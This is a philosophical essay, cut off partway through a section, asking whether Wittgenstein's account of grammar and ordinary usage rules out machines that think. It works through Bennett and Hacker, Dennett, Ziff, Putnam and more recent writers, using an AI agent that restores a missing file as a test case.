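# Does ordinary language settle whether machines can think, if ordinary language changes?

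## What Wittgenstein meant by grammar and what he said about thinking machines

The dispute over whether machines can think is partly about the word "think". Suppose someone reads an error message and says, "The machine thinks the file is missing," and a colleague replies that machines cannot think. The colleague may be making a factual claim, like the claim that penguins cannot fly. Somebody would then have to examine machines to find out whether it is true, and a new machine might make it false. Or the colleague may be reminding the speaker of a rule, as a chess teacher does when saying that a bishop cannot move to a square of a different colour. Nobody learns that rule by testing bishops, and a new bishop could not make it false.

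Some philosophers take the reply in the second way. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge and traced many philosophical puzzles to misunderstandings about how words work. They focus on psychological predicates, which are words and phrases that ascribe a mental state, act or ability, such as "thinks", "believes" or "is in pain". They hold that the rules for these words settle whether machines can think, and that engineers have nothing to add. The main objection is that people change the rules for their words. Judging that objection requires knowing what kind of rules these are and what Wittgenstein wrote in his few short remarks about machines.

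### The basic terms

Wittgenstein called these rules "grammar". He meant all the rules that fix what it makes sense to say with a word, which include more than the rules of sentence structure. "The number 3 is green" is a well-formed sentence, but it breaks the grammar of "number". Moyal-Sharrock (2023), in *Wittgenstein's grammar*, recounts an objection to this use of the word from his Cambridge colleague G. E. Moore. Moore granted that "Three men was working" is bad grammar, but doubted that a philosopher who talks of two colours filling one spot in the visual field at once makes a similar mistake. Wittgenstein answered that the rules are of the same kind, because both exclude things it makes no sense to say, and that philosophers happen to have argued about some of these rules and not others.

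Some sentences, called grammatical statements, look like reports of fact but express a rule of this sort. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) gives the example "Every rod has a length". Nobody established this by measuring rods. It amounts to saying that we call something "the length of a rod" but call nothing "the length of a sphere". A useful sign of a grammatical statement is that people cannot imagine its opposite, such as a rod with no length. Wittgenstein also compares "Sensations are private", which sounds like a deep truth about sensations, with "One plays patience by oneself", and suggests that the two are about equally deep.

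A criterion is evidence, usually behaviour in a setting, that counts in favour of applying a word because of what the word means. Wittgenstein, in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, explains the idea with a disease. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation that a certain bacillus causes. Whoever finds the bacillus has found the criterion. Whoever finds only a sore throat has found a symptom, something that experience has shown to go along with the bacillus. Toothache works in a similar way. We learn the word from people who hold their cheeks, and if it turned out that a red patch always appeared on the cheek too, the patch would be a symptom. Ask why holding the cheek should count at all and the reasons run out; Wittgenstein says that here we have come down to conventions. (The cases are not quite alike. The bacillus settles the diagnosis, while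 a held cheek only counts in favour of toothache, since people can pretend.)

A language-game is a way of using words together with the activity it belongs to. In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. Reporting a pain is also a language-game, in which one person says where it hurts and others ask questions or fetch help. Each language-game makes sense only against a form of life, the shared ways of living and reacting behind it. Children cry when they hurt themselves, and adults comfort them and then teach them words to use in place of crying. The teaching relies on these reactions. Moyal-Sharrock (2024), in *Language, all said and done*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark in a lecture that nobody could teach "pain" to a child who beamed when hurt and shrieked for no reason.

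### Rules and regularities

People regularly say many things that no rule requires them to say, and no rule forbids most of the sentences they never say. Probably nobody has ever said "My dentist keeps eleven geese on a barge", but the sentence makes perfect sense. Wittgenstein's example "Milk me sugar" uses equally ordinary words but makes no sense as an order. A tally of what people say would put both at zero. So whether people say something is weak evidence of whether grammar allows it.

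Wittgenstein suggests better evidence when he considers a spectator who works out the rules of a game by watching it played. The spectator must be able to tell mistakes from correct moves, and can do so from how the players behave. Someone who makes a slip of the tongue, for instance, stops and corrects it. Moyal-Sharrock, following the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker, also counts how people explain meanings and correct each other's errors as evidence. A speaker's own conviction is not enough, because on Wittgenstein's account a person can think he is obeying a rule when he is not, and if that were impossible there would be no rule.

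In the office, then, how many people say that the machine thinks the file is missing matters little compared with what they do next. Suppose a newcomer asks how long the machine has suspected this and whether the loss has upset it. If her colleagues laugh and explain that it is only a way of talking, they have shown her a limit on how they use "thinks". If they answer in earnest, the limit is somewhere else or no longer exists. The reply "machines cannot think" is also a correction, so it is some evidence of a rule, but not much if everyone else in the room ignores it.

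### The remarks on machines, in order of date

Wittgenstein's earliest remark on thinking machines is a notebook entry of February 1931, which Nyiri prints in German in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*. Wittgenstein writes that people say a machine cannot think or have pains, and that this depends on what one understands by having pains. He can imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a person in pain. He then adds a correction, that he can call another person a machine that has pains, meaning the other's body, and can say the same of his own. He is already treating the issue as one about the meaning of a psychological predicate, and calling something a machine does not by itself rule out its having pains.

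The *Blue Book* discusses thinking machines in two passages. Before the first, Wittgenstein suggests that thinking is essentially operating with signs, which we do with the hand when we write and with the mouth when we speak. Somebody may object that thinking is a private event in consciousness, and he says that people express this objection by asking "Could a machine think?" He puts off answering and asks a parallel question, whether a machine can have toothache. His students will want to say that it can't. He concludes that the impossibility they mean is "a logical one", since they plainly aren't just reporting that no machine has had toothache in our past experience.

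Wittgenstein's claim is about what kind of "can't" we mean when we say that a machine can't have toothache. He tells his students that they will be inclined to say this and asks what sort of statement it would be, but he doesn't assert it himself. Nor does he state the rule that would make it impossible. For toothache, the rule is easy to supply, since the criteria involve teeth and cheeks. For thinking, it is much harder, because the suggestion he is defending at that moment, that thinking is operating with signs, would seem, if anything, to imply that some machines can think.

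The second passage comes much later in the dictation, when Wittgenstein is discussing the idea that minds appear once animal bodies become complex enough. He says the trouble with "Is it possible for a machine to think?" is that "A machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical", as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He jokingly adds in brackets: what colour could it be, since it obviously has none of the colours known to us? Anyone who went looking for an unknown colour would be mistaking a rule of grammar for a gap in human knowledge. Wittgenstein contrasts this with a question someone might have asked a century earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. Inventors answered that question by building the machine, but he says the trouble with the question about thinking is not that we have yet to find a machine that could do the job.

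Livengood and Sytsma's *Empirical Investigations* discusses these passages alongside the mathematician Alan Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll. It distinguishes two readings of Wittgenstein. On the straightforward reading, whether a machine can think is a conceptual matter, while whether it can liquefy a gas is an empirical one. On the more nuanced reading, Wittgenstein wants to know why the question about thinking is liable to bewitch us when the question about gas is not. The surrounding text favours the second reading. He writes "seems", and immediately says that our language is tempting us into a misleading analogy and that our way of expressing ourselves is causing the trouble. A better machine would not remove the puzzle on either reading, but he has ruled out thinking machines only on the first, which is the reading his followers need.

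In the *Investigations* the tone is different. At §281 an imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein is saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. He replies that one can say that something has sensations, sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". He mentions neither thinking nor machines here. The brackets show that he means resemblance in behaviour. He does not say how close it must be, but his examples suggest that it need not be very close. He says a little later that one cannot get the idea of pain to take hold on a stone, but that the difficulty vanishes with a wriggling fly.

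Wittgenstein also considers counterexamples. A pot in a fairy tale can see and hear, but he replies that it can also talk. The storyteller has made it resemble a human being. Children say that their dolls are in pain, which Wittgenstein calls a secondary use of the concept. He asks us to imagine people who ascribed pain only to inanimate things and pitied only dolls. It is hard to make sense of them, because playing at pain gets its point from how we treat people who really are hurt.

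Wittgenstein returns to machines in §359 with the questions "Could a machine think?" and "Could it be in pain?" He responds by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, and says it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In §360 an interlocutor objects that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein replies that this is not an empirical statement. He says that we speak of thinking only "of a human being and what is like one", though we also say it of dolls "and no doubt of spirits too". He ends the section by telling the reader to "Look at the word 'to think' as a tool."

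Much argument has rested on these few lines, which leave a lot open. The book is full of unattributed voices, and the protest that machines cannot think may well be the critic's. Wittgenstein himself replies that the protest is not empirical, and then describes how the word "think" is used, without mentioning machines. The dolls and spirits make that description looser still. A doll has roughly the shape of a person but does nothing, while a spirit, at least in stories, acts like a person but has no ordinary body. If both can count as "like" a human being for some purposes, then likeness is not one fixed measure, and a reader cannot tell from these lines whether talk about machines resembles talk about dolls, talk about flies, or neither.

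Readers also disagree about the remark about tools. Nyiri thinks it gives the discussion a new direction, because people can change what they use a tool for, and so could come to use "think" differently. The text allows this reading but doesn't require it. Early in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares words to the hammer, pliers and glue-pot in a toolbox to show how varied their jobs are, and the later remark is most plainly read as advice to look at what job "think" does. That job could change, but the advice doesn't imply that it will. Nyiri grants that Wittgenstein, who died before computers drew public attention, had little reason to speculate about changed attitudes to machines.

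Weiberg (2021), in *Philosophical Concepts, the Ideal of Sublimation, and the "Unpredictability of Human Behaviour"*, highlights a remark from the late 1940s in which Wittgenstein says that "think" is an everyday word, like every other psychological term, and that nobody should expect it to have a unified use. If he is right, a one-line rule for "think" will probably misdescribe how the word is used, and that includes the line about human beings and what is like them.

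### From rules of use to "machines cannot think"

None of these passages contains a full argument that machines cannot think. One can assemble such an argument from them, in the following steps.

1. The rules for using a word fix what it means.
2. Where those rules give a combination of words no place, the combination says nothing, true or false.
3. The present rules for "think" give it a place only with human beings and what behaves like them.
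4. No machine behaves like a human being in the way those rules require.
5. So, by the present rules, "a machine thinks" says nothing.
6. The present rules are the only ones that bear on the question, now or later. **(The objection from change attacks this premise.)**
7. So machines cannot think, and no discovery about machines could show that they can.

The first premise is stronger than Wittgenstein's own claim. He equates the meaning of a word with its use "for a large class of cases", but explicitly not for all. His opponents can dispute whether psychological predicates belong to that class.

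Premise 4 raises a different difficulty, which does not depend on language changing. If "behaves like" means what it appears to mean, we find out whether a machine behaves like a human being by watching the machine. A machine could then come to satisfy the present rules without any change in them, and the claim in step 7 that no discovery could matter would be false. Someone defending that claim has to say that the likeness includes more than behaviour on a given occasion, perhaps a living body, a childhood, or a place among people who pity and blame one another. Wittgenstein's stress on forms of life gives that reply some support. But §281 uses the words "behaves like", and the fly counts as similar enough because it wriggles, so the reply needs further argument.

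### A standard, and a fixed standard

Premise 6 conflates two claims. The first is that grammar is a standard, in the sense that its rules determine whether a use of a word is correct at any given time, and no fact can show a rule to be false. The second is that this standard doesn't change.

Wittgenstein's remark about the standard metre helps to distinguish changing a standard from discovering a fact. He says the metre bar in Paris is the one thing of which we can say neither that it is a metre long nor that it is not, because people use it to measure everything else. In 1960 the body responsible for the metre retired the bar and defined the unit by a wavelength of light. The bar had been a genuine standard until then, and nobody had discovered that it was not a metre long.

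His writings strongly support the first claim but give very little support to the second. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein says that a word has the meaning someone has given it, not a meaning given by some power independent of us that scientists could investigate. He notes that doctors use the names of diseases without deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and that people are easily persuaded to define a word by what used to be a symptom. He even allows that one might call a decaying tooth that does not ache a case of "unconscious toothache". He accepts this as new terminology, so long as nobody supposes that dentists have discovered a strange new kind of pain. In the *Investigations*, he remarks that new language-games come into existence while others fall out of use.

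Later Wittgensteinians can insist on the authority of grammar and still accept all this. Moyal-Sharrock writes of the "certainty" of grammar and, a few lines later, gives the example of "husband" used for a man married to another man. Speakers who accept the newer use keep some of the old criteria, such as being a male partner in a marriage, and drop the requirement of a wife. Moyal-Sharrock also holds that no individual controls such changes, and in her earlier essay she argues that facts condition our rules without justifying them. So a rule can bind each speaker today and change over a generation without any individual ever controlling it.

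A defender of premise 6 could reply that if chess players agreed to let bishops move to squares of the other colour, they would be playing a different game, and bishops still could not make that move in the original one. Similarly, people who apply "think" to machines under new rules may be answering a new question without changing the answer to the old one. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether a word can still express the same concept after the rules for its use change, and the examples of the metre, the bishop and the husband do not obviously support the same answer.

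Philosophers have taken four positions on the argument. On the present-usage view, the current rules for psychological predicates exclude machines, so the argument succeeds. On the changing-grammar view, the rules matter but change with practice, so premise 6 is false and machines can cease to be excluded. On the facts-first view, the argument first fails at premise 1, because psychological predicates refer to real states, and the nature of those states, not usage, determines where the predicates apply. On the decision view, existing concepts leave the matter open or serve us badly, and people must choose how to use them.

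## The view that present usage excludes machines

The Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker has defended the present-usage view for decades, most fully in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett. The book is mainly about brains. Neuroscientists often write that brains believe, decide and remember, and Bennett and Hacker argue that these descriptions make no sense. Anthony Kenny had made their central point about brains in 1971. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle criticised the book, and Bennett and Hacker responded in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006). They discuss computers there in only a couple of paragraphs, but hold them to the same standard as brains. Stuart Shanker, who wrote about Wittgenstein and artificial intelligence, held a similar view, though he also warned of a conceptual revolution.

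### Sense before truth

Bennett and Hacker start from the premise that a sentence must make sense to be true, and must be true to explain anything. Before a neuroscientist can find out whether a brain believes something, or an engineer whether a computer does, people must agree on what would count as believing it. No experiment can produce that agreement, because without it nobody would know what the experiment was testing.

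Hacker (2015), in *Some Remarks on Philosophy and on Wittgenstein's Conception of Philosophy*, gives an example of such an inquiry. Many philosophers take believing to be a mental state, and some identify it with a state of the brain. Hacker reminds them how people talk about mental states such as being in pain or concentrating hard. These states last for a while, can be interrupted, and end when the person falls asleep. But someone who believes that the First World War began in 1914 still believes it when she is asleep, and her believing it can't be interrupted halfway through. Hacker concludes that believing is not a state of any kind, and so not a state of the brain. He compares this to the rule that one can't checkmate in draughts.

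Hacker consulted no brain scans, and he holds that none could have helped, because a competent speaker already knows everything the argument needs. A neuroscientist could reply that she uses "state" more broadly, to include lasting conditions such as immunity to measles. Hacker's reminders would not prove her wrong. They would show that she can't assume that what holds for pain also holds for belief, which is a modest result but a useful one. (Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, sees the strongest objection to Bennett and Hacker in the naturalism of W. V. Quine, who denied any sharp line between conceptual truths and factual ones.)

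### What a being must be able to show

Bennett and Hacker hold that it makes sense to ascribe a psychological attribute to a being only if it makes sense to describe that being as behaving in a way that exhibits the attribute. The being need not be exhibiting it now. A man can be in pain and hide it, but he is the sort of being that can wince. Nothing an oyster could do would count as behaving thoughtfully, so the claim that an oyster is deep in thought is meaningless rather than false.

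Critics have taken this for behaviourism, the doctrine that being in pain consists in behaving in certain ways. Bennett and Hacker deny the charge. They distinguish pain from the evidence for it, and claim only that some of the evidence is part of the meaning of the word "pain". Humphries agrees that the charge fails.

They base the requirement on how scientists find correlations. A neuroscientist who discovers that a pattern of brain activity accompanies pain has found a symptom, in Wittgenstein's sense. To do so, the neuroscientist must first have identified people in pain by other means, and those means must ultimately be criteria, such as screams and winces.

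Suppose an engineer announces that she has found the pattern in a computer's circuits that is its belief that a file is missing. She must have matched the pattern against occasions when the computer had that belief, and must have identified those occasions without using the pattern. If nothing a computer does counts as showing belief, there were no such occasions. She could instead start by finding a similar pattern in people, where the criteria for belief are not in doubt. Bennett and Hacker would say that she had then found a correlation that holds for people, and that she still had to explain what it would be for a computer to believe anything.

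This is a good argument against settling the matter only by looking inside machines. It leaves open whether anything a computer does counts as showing belief. Bennett and Hacker rely on examples to address that question.

### Slide-rules and filing cabinets

Bennett and Hacker grant that people say computers remember things, search their memories and calculate, and joke about a slow computer "thinking things over". They regard all this as a manner of speaking. In their view, we store information in a computer as we store it in a filing cabinet, which remembers nothing. We use a computer to get the result of a calculation as engineers once used a slide-rule, a ruler with a sliding strip and numbered scales. The user lines up two marks and reads off the product, but the slide-rule does no arithmetic. Bennett and Hacker say that calculating literally requires grasping a wide range of concepts,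 knowing and following many rules, and understanding various operations, which computers "do not and cannot" do.

Hardly anyone would dispute that a slide-rule can produce correct answers without calculating. The claim that computers cannot calculate is much stronger, because it requires that every computer, including those nobody has built, lack whatever the slide-rule lacks. Bennett and Hacker say that what is missing is a grasp of concepts, the ability to follow rules, and understanding. But "grasps", "follows a rule" and "understands" are themselves psychological predicates, so by Bennett and Hacker's own method the next question is what behaviour would show that something had these abilities.

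Hacker's criteria for understanding English include responding cogently to what people say in it (passing the butter when asked, for example), reporting what they said and explaining what the words mean. Slide-rules and filing cabinets can do none of these things, and the ordinary office computers of 2006 could do very little. Today's language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing, give cogent replies, accurate reports and good explanations. The comparison with slide-rules doesn't show that this falls short of understanding English, though Hacker may have other grounds for saying so.

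Philosophers who exclude machines disagree about the word "calculate". The American philosopher Paul Ziff defended a similar exclusion in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), but according to Long's *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), he was willing to say that robots may calculate and denied only that they literally reason. Ziff and Hacker are both careful native speakers judging what it makes sense to say, so if they disagree about this word, its present rules are less plain than "cannot" suggests.

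### Parts and wholes

Bennett and Hacker's best-known charge is that neuroscientists commit the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part of something what makes sense only of the whole ("mereology" is the study of parts and wholes). They trace the point to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man pities, learns or thinks with his soul than to say that his soul does these things. They give the examples of a clock, which keeps time though the pulley inside it doesn't, and an aeroplane, which flies though its engines don't. In the same way, it is a person who sees a bus coming and jumps back, not her brain, though she needs her brain to do both. The principle has exceptions, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. They also admit that the mistake is strictly a bad description that leads people to draw bad inferences, whereas a fallacy is itself a bad inference.

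Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing thought to a computer is a different mistake from the mereological fallacy, because a computer is not part of an animal. Anyone who takes the brain to be a computer, and then says that this computer thinks, is "doubly mistaken". The mereological fallacy is therefore the wrong argument to use against thinking machines. If anything, the clock and the aeroplane support the opposite view, because they are machines that do things their parts cannot do. The principle is still of some use here. By this principle, we would ask whether a whole robot thinks, or a program together with everything it operates, rather than whether the chips or the stored numbers do.

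Kenny's earlier version also covers computers. He called the mistake the "homunculus fallacy", after the little man (*homunculus*) who, in naive theories of vision, sits inside the head and looks at the images from the eyes. The little man explains nothing, because his own sight would need explaining. As Balderas Rosas (2014) recounts in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, Kenny defined the fallacy broadly, as applying predicates proper to human beings to things that are not sufficiently like human beings. A computer can fail that test as easily as a brain can. But his principle has the same difficulty as Wittgenstein's "behaves like", because people have to look at a machine to find out how like us it is.

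### "Sort of" believing

In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, Dennett (2007) agrees with Bennett and Hacker that brains have no fully-fledged beliefs. But he takes it to be an empirical fact that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and believing, and he thinks the likeness justifies extending ordinary usage to cover them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor while having only a hazy idea of what doctors are. Similarly, he says, something in a person's brain can sort of believe that a door just in front of her is open. He would also apply such words to computers in the same weakened sense.

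This draws on what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Balderas Rosas explains how Dennett combines this stance with engineering. A designer might first say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. She then divides the program into parts that do simpler jobs, such as listing the possible moves and comparing them, and divides those parts again. Each part needs less intelligence than the one above it, until she reaches jobs that a simple mechanism can do and that she can describe without psychological words. On this account, it is harmless to think of the parts as little men in the head, provided each is less intelligent than the last and the series ends.

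Bennett and Hacker accept what Dennett says about the child who says "Daddy is a doctor" and, when someone asks where the doctor is, points to his office. She meets some of the criteria for believing that he is a doctor and some for not believing it, so we can ascribe the belief to her in a weakened sense. A part of a brain meets none of these criteria, since it can't say anything or point at anything. They concede some similarity between what goes on in a brain and what a person does in deciding, but they find at least as much between a brain and an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also ask whether, if believing that the door is open gives a person a reason to walk through it, sort-of believing it gives part of a brain a sort-of reason for a sort of action. Until Dennett says which of the usual inferences still hold when "believe" is applied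 to parts of brains, his readers can't tell what he has explained.

Dennett had also recommended a precedent for extending psychological predicates, the linguist Noam Chomsky's use of "cognize". Chomsky holds that human beings, even newborns, cognize the principles of a universal grammar that underlies every language, and he offers cognizing as an extended kind of knowing. Bennett and Hacker list the differences: people who cognize something cannot say what it is, do not recognise it when told, never learned it, cannot teach it and never forget it. They add ironically, "Apart from that, cognizing is just like knowing!" The example shows why it is fair to ask anyone who extends a psychological predicate to keep enough of its connections with saying, learning and recognising for the word to remain informative.

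Their objections are much stronger against brain parts than against machines. Brain parts can't say or point to anything, but a computer program can at least produce sentences and mark places on a map. The comparison with cognizing even strengthens the case for machines. A language model explaining the rules of chess to a beginner states what it is supposed to know, and by ordinary standards the beginner learns from it. The model has far more of what goes with knowing than Chomsky's newborn does.

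Bennett and Hacker accept some extensions of a word by analogy. They cite physicists who treated electricity as a flowing liquid and got a mathematical theory that they could test. They say that Dennett's stretched vocabulary has produced nothing comparable, and that we learn no engineering by saying that a thermostat sort of believes the room is too hot. This particular complaint is about results and has little to do with grammar, so it would lapse if scientists got a well-tested theory by speaking of what a machine believes.

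### The reply to the charge of conservatism

In a note, Bennett and Hacker answer the obvious objection that they are defending old habits of speech against new knowledge. They say they are describing the concepts neuroscientists use now, and that neuroscientists plainly mean their psychological words in the current sense. "This places no constraint on conceptual innovation", they write, although new concepts will have to face the same scrutiny for confusion as the old ones. They allow, for example, that scientists could agree to call a brain conscious whenever it is in the state that accompanies the person's being conscious, though they see no use for this convention and think it would depend on the ordinary use of the word. According to Balderas Rosas, their criticism also exempts a speaker who uses a word in a derived sense, extends it by analogy, uses it with a separate meaning, or speaks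 figuratively.

The reply is convincing, but it greatly limits the present-usage view. If Bennett and Hacker describe only current concepts, "cannot" in their sentence about computers has to mean that the current concept of calculating gives "the computer calculates" no literal use. Speakers in 2050 may have a different concept, and Bennett and Hacker have said nothing about what those speakers could truly say with the same words. They do not assert premise 6, that only the present rules ever bear on the question, and given their reply they couldn't use that premise against someone who openly proposed a new rule.

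The remaining argument still has some force. A salesman who says a computer remembers its customers may want them to draw the usual conclusions, such as that it knows them and would be sorry to lose them. If someone objects, he can't claim he meant "remembers" in a special sense and still keep those conclusions. Bennett and Hacker make this complaint about J. Z. Young, a biologist who held that brains contain knowledge just as books and computers do. They think Young meant "knowledge" in its customary sense, so they hold him to the customary rules for using the word.

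The reply doesn't explain how to tell when an innovation has taken place. Words mostly change as "husband" did, without any individual being in control, so there is often no announcement to look for. In an interview that Garvey reports in *Peter Hacker tells James Garvey that neuroscientists are talking nonsense*, Hacker complains of hearing people on the BBC talk about what their brains tell them to do, and calls it "pretty pernicious". He hears many people talking in the new way and concludes that many people are confused. He may be right, but someone who allows new concepts needs a way to tell a common confusion from a new use, and the reply to Dennett and Searle doesn't supply one. (Machiel Keestra and Stephen Cowley, among others, have criticised how Bennett and Hacker appeal to usage.)

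### An agent and a missing file

If we consider only present concepts, and the rules for using them are exactly as Bennett and Hacker describe, do those rules still exclude the machines of 2026?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal over many steps, for hours if necessary, and can open files, run other programs and send messages. Suppose a user asks one for a sales report, but the file of March figures is not in its folder. The agent searches the neighbouring folders, finds nothing, restores a copy from last week's backup and checks that the totals match. When the user asks why it opened the backup, it replies that the March file was missing.

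In one of Bennett and Hacker's own cases, a child sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it. They accept that we can say she thinks the cat is under the sofa, even if she says nothing. Brain parts fail this test because they can't toddle, look under things or look puzzled when there is no cat. The agent doesn't toddle either, but it looks in sensible places, changes course when it finds nothing, and answers questions afterwards. It seems to meet some of the criteria for thinking that the file is missing, and meeting some of them was enough for the child.

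A defender of the present-usage view can say that the agent only seems to look and to answer, because looking for something requires a purpose and answering a question requires understanding it. On this view, the agent's movements of data resemble looking and answering only as a puppet's movements resemble dancing. That may be true, but it changes the argument. Bennett and Hacker offered behaviour as the test of whether psychological predicates make sense when applied to a thing. If a reader must decide whether the thing has purposes and understanding before counting anything it does as behaviour, the test isn't enough on its own. This difficulty goes unnoticed with oysters because they do nothing that resembles looking for something or answering a question.

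The rest of the case against the agent must therefore depend on something other than its performance. Philosophers sympathetic to Wittgenstein have suggested two other requirements, being alive and taking part in a human practice.

### Being alive

Ziff argued from the start that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that robots are "mechanisms, not organisms, not living creatures". According to Long, he meant this as a point about English. The phrase "feels tired" can only take a subject that refers to a living thing, so "the robot feels tired" contradicts itself. Ziff also argued that a robot's behaviour depends on the whim of its maker, who could just as easily build it to act exhausted after lifting a feather. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that Ziff's argument does not depend on the state of technology. It applies to the agent with the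 missing file as well as to the robots of 1959.

In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) reports a related argument that Ziff put to him in conversation. Suppose something looks and grows like a flower, but you take it apart and find gears, wheels and tiny furnaces. You would say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". Ziff infers that people judge whether a thing is alive by its structure, and that since nothing can be conscious without being alive, no behaviour could show that a mechanism is conscious.

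Putnam accepts the link between consciousness and life but thinks Ziff has generalised from plants. Plants don't do much, so we naturally judge whether they are alive by their structure. With something that acts like an animal or a person, behaviour and the way it is organised matter more, and speakers are inclined both to call it alive and to deny that it is. Putnam imagines two artificial beings with the same psychology, one made of soft tissue and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account, we might have to call the first alive and conscious and the second a mere machine. Putnam finds nothing in the meaning of "alive" that requires this. He adds that most people can imagine a robot thinking or falling in love, which they couldn't do if "a living robot" were a contradiction like "a married bachelor".

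This is much the same test that Wittgenstein used for grammatical statements. It does not settle the matter, because people often think they have imagined one thing when they have imagined another. Long suspects that people who picture a thinking robot are only picturing one that simulates human behaviour. Still, anyone who treats "robots can't think" as a grammatical rule has to explain why so many competent speakers understand stories in which robots think.

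Long offers a deeper reason for making life a condition. When we see a fly struggling, we understand its movements as an attempt to get free because we know something of what flies need and avoid. A battery-driven toy beetle could make the same movements, but once we knew it was a toy, we would learn nothing from them about what it wanted. A robot on an assembly line may "try" again and again to weld a badly placed joint, but any frustrated intention belongs to the people who run the line. Hacker similarly says in *Men, minds and machines* (1990) that machines have only the purposes for which people designed them. By this standard the user, not the agent, was really trying to find the March figures, and used the agent to do it.

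Long's appeal to needs explains better than Ziff's rule why life should matter, but it also changes the rule. If living things can think because they have needs of their own, then life matters only because it is the only source of needs that we know. Long says it is "not at all obvious" how something lifeless could have needs. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns what can be built, and a builder could in principle remove it. He also recommends his notion of animate behaviour as "clearly empirical", since we can check whether something is a living organism. Anyone who adopts that notion has to accept that findings about what an artefact is may bear on whether it thinks.

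Not all Wittgensteinians find a life requirement in Wittgenstein. Long quotes Oswald Hanfling, who thought that artefacts behaving just as we do would satisfy the condition in §281, and that people would need psychological vocabulary to deal with them. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, observes that a thing can resemble and behave like a living human being without being human or alive. He argues that machines could come to share the human form of life, and takes no stand on whether they would then count as living. He also suspects that much of the appeal of the life requirement comes from people's bias towards their own kind, but acknowledges that this gives no reason to think the requirement false.

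### Taking part in a human practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, bases the exclusion on human practices. He says other recent Wittgensteinian work on language models has mostly asked how to classify the machine. O'Connor concludes that behaviour alone can't establish whether a model is a fellow player in our language-games, and Mollema warns against ascribing psychological predicates to it. Fenoglio instead examines the exchange between person and machine, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep score on one another. If you tell me that the shop is open, I hold you to it. I may ask how you know, and if I go there and find it shut, I blame you and trust you less next time.

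Fenoglio argues that when people talk with language models, only the people hold a speaker to account. Suppose an agent reports that the March file is missing when it is in the folder. The user has to judge the report wrong, and the user or the company bears the consequences of the late sales figures. If nobody had read the message, it would have had no standing. Fenoglio thinks a more capable agent would change none of this and would only make people more likely to forget it. His test concerns a thing's position among those who hold one another to account, and he writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion".

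Fenoglio applies this to experiments on whether language models can report their own internal states. In one, a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. The model showed a limited and very unreliable ability to report the concept. Fenoglio thinks that even a reliable ability would establish only a causal link between the state and the report, and that people could not hold the model to its report as they hold a witness to testimony. Likewise, he says that when interacting models settle on shared conventions, these count as norms only if human beings adopt them at some point.

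Fenoglio's criterion deals with the missing file more directly than the comparison with slide-rules does, because someone who uses it can grant everything the agent did and deny that any of it matters. But it gives up Bennett and Hacker's test of what a being can show in its behaviour. It also seems wrong for many of the words it is supposed to govern. A fox that charges its prey sees it, and the toddler thinks that the cat is under the sofa, though people hold foxes to no commitments and toddlers to few. Scorekeeping may well be part of what it takes to assert or promise something, but it is much less plausible as a condition for seeing something or thinking that it is in a certain place. A defender of the present-usage view who relies on Fenoglio's criterion therefore needs a different reason to deny that the agent thinks the file is missing, and may only be able to deny that it told anyone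 so.

Fenoglio's criterion also makes the exclusion depend on what people do. He rejects only the inference that a machine has the relevant position because it has certain abilities, and leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire that position under future institutional arrangements. A society could begin to require reasons from its machines, bar them from certain work when they broke their word, and let them challenge people in return. No rule of present English forbids people to try this, though no engineer could bring it about alone. It is hard to say in advance whether these changes would give machines the position or only a good imitation of it.

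## The view that grammar changes with the practices it belongs to

If machines have no standing among speakers because of how people treat them, they may gain it when people treat them differently. On the changing-grammar view, every rule for a psychological predicate similarly depends on people's practices and may change with them. People who take this view agree with Hacker about the authority of grammar and deny only that the present rules are permanent. Nyiri, a Hungarian philosopher, argued for the view in 1989, starting from Wittgenstein's general remarks about how language changes, most of which are not about machines.

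### How language-games begin and end

In §23 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein lists some of the many things people do with words, such as giving orders, guessing riddles, thanking, cursing and praying. He says the variety isn't fixed, and that old language-games "become obsolete and get forgotten" as new ones appear.

The challenge to a duel is obsolete. In 1800 a gentleman who felt insulted could demand satisfaction. The demand obliged the other man to apologise or fight, and if they fought, both had to find seconds and agree on weapons. Such demands fell out of use because men gave up duelling, not because anyone showed that they were false or confused. Someone who demands satisfaction today is probably complaining about a faulty product.

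Wittgenstein adds that changes in mathematics give a rough picture of what he means. Young children learn that they can't take 7 from 4. A few years later they learn the rules for negative numbers, and the same problem has an answer. "You can't" is no longer the right reply because the children have learned a new use of the minus sign, not because anyone has discovered how to take seven apples from four. Whether they still have their old concept of subtraction is a separate question.

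Dueling is a single practice, and people could give it up without changing much else. The word "think" has a part in almost everything people do with one another, so if the rules for using it change, they will have to change while most of those activities continue.

### The river and its bed

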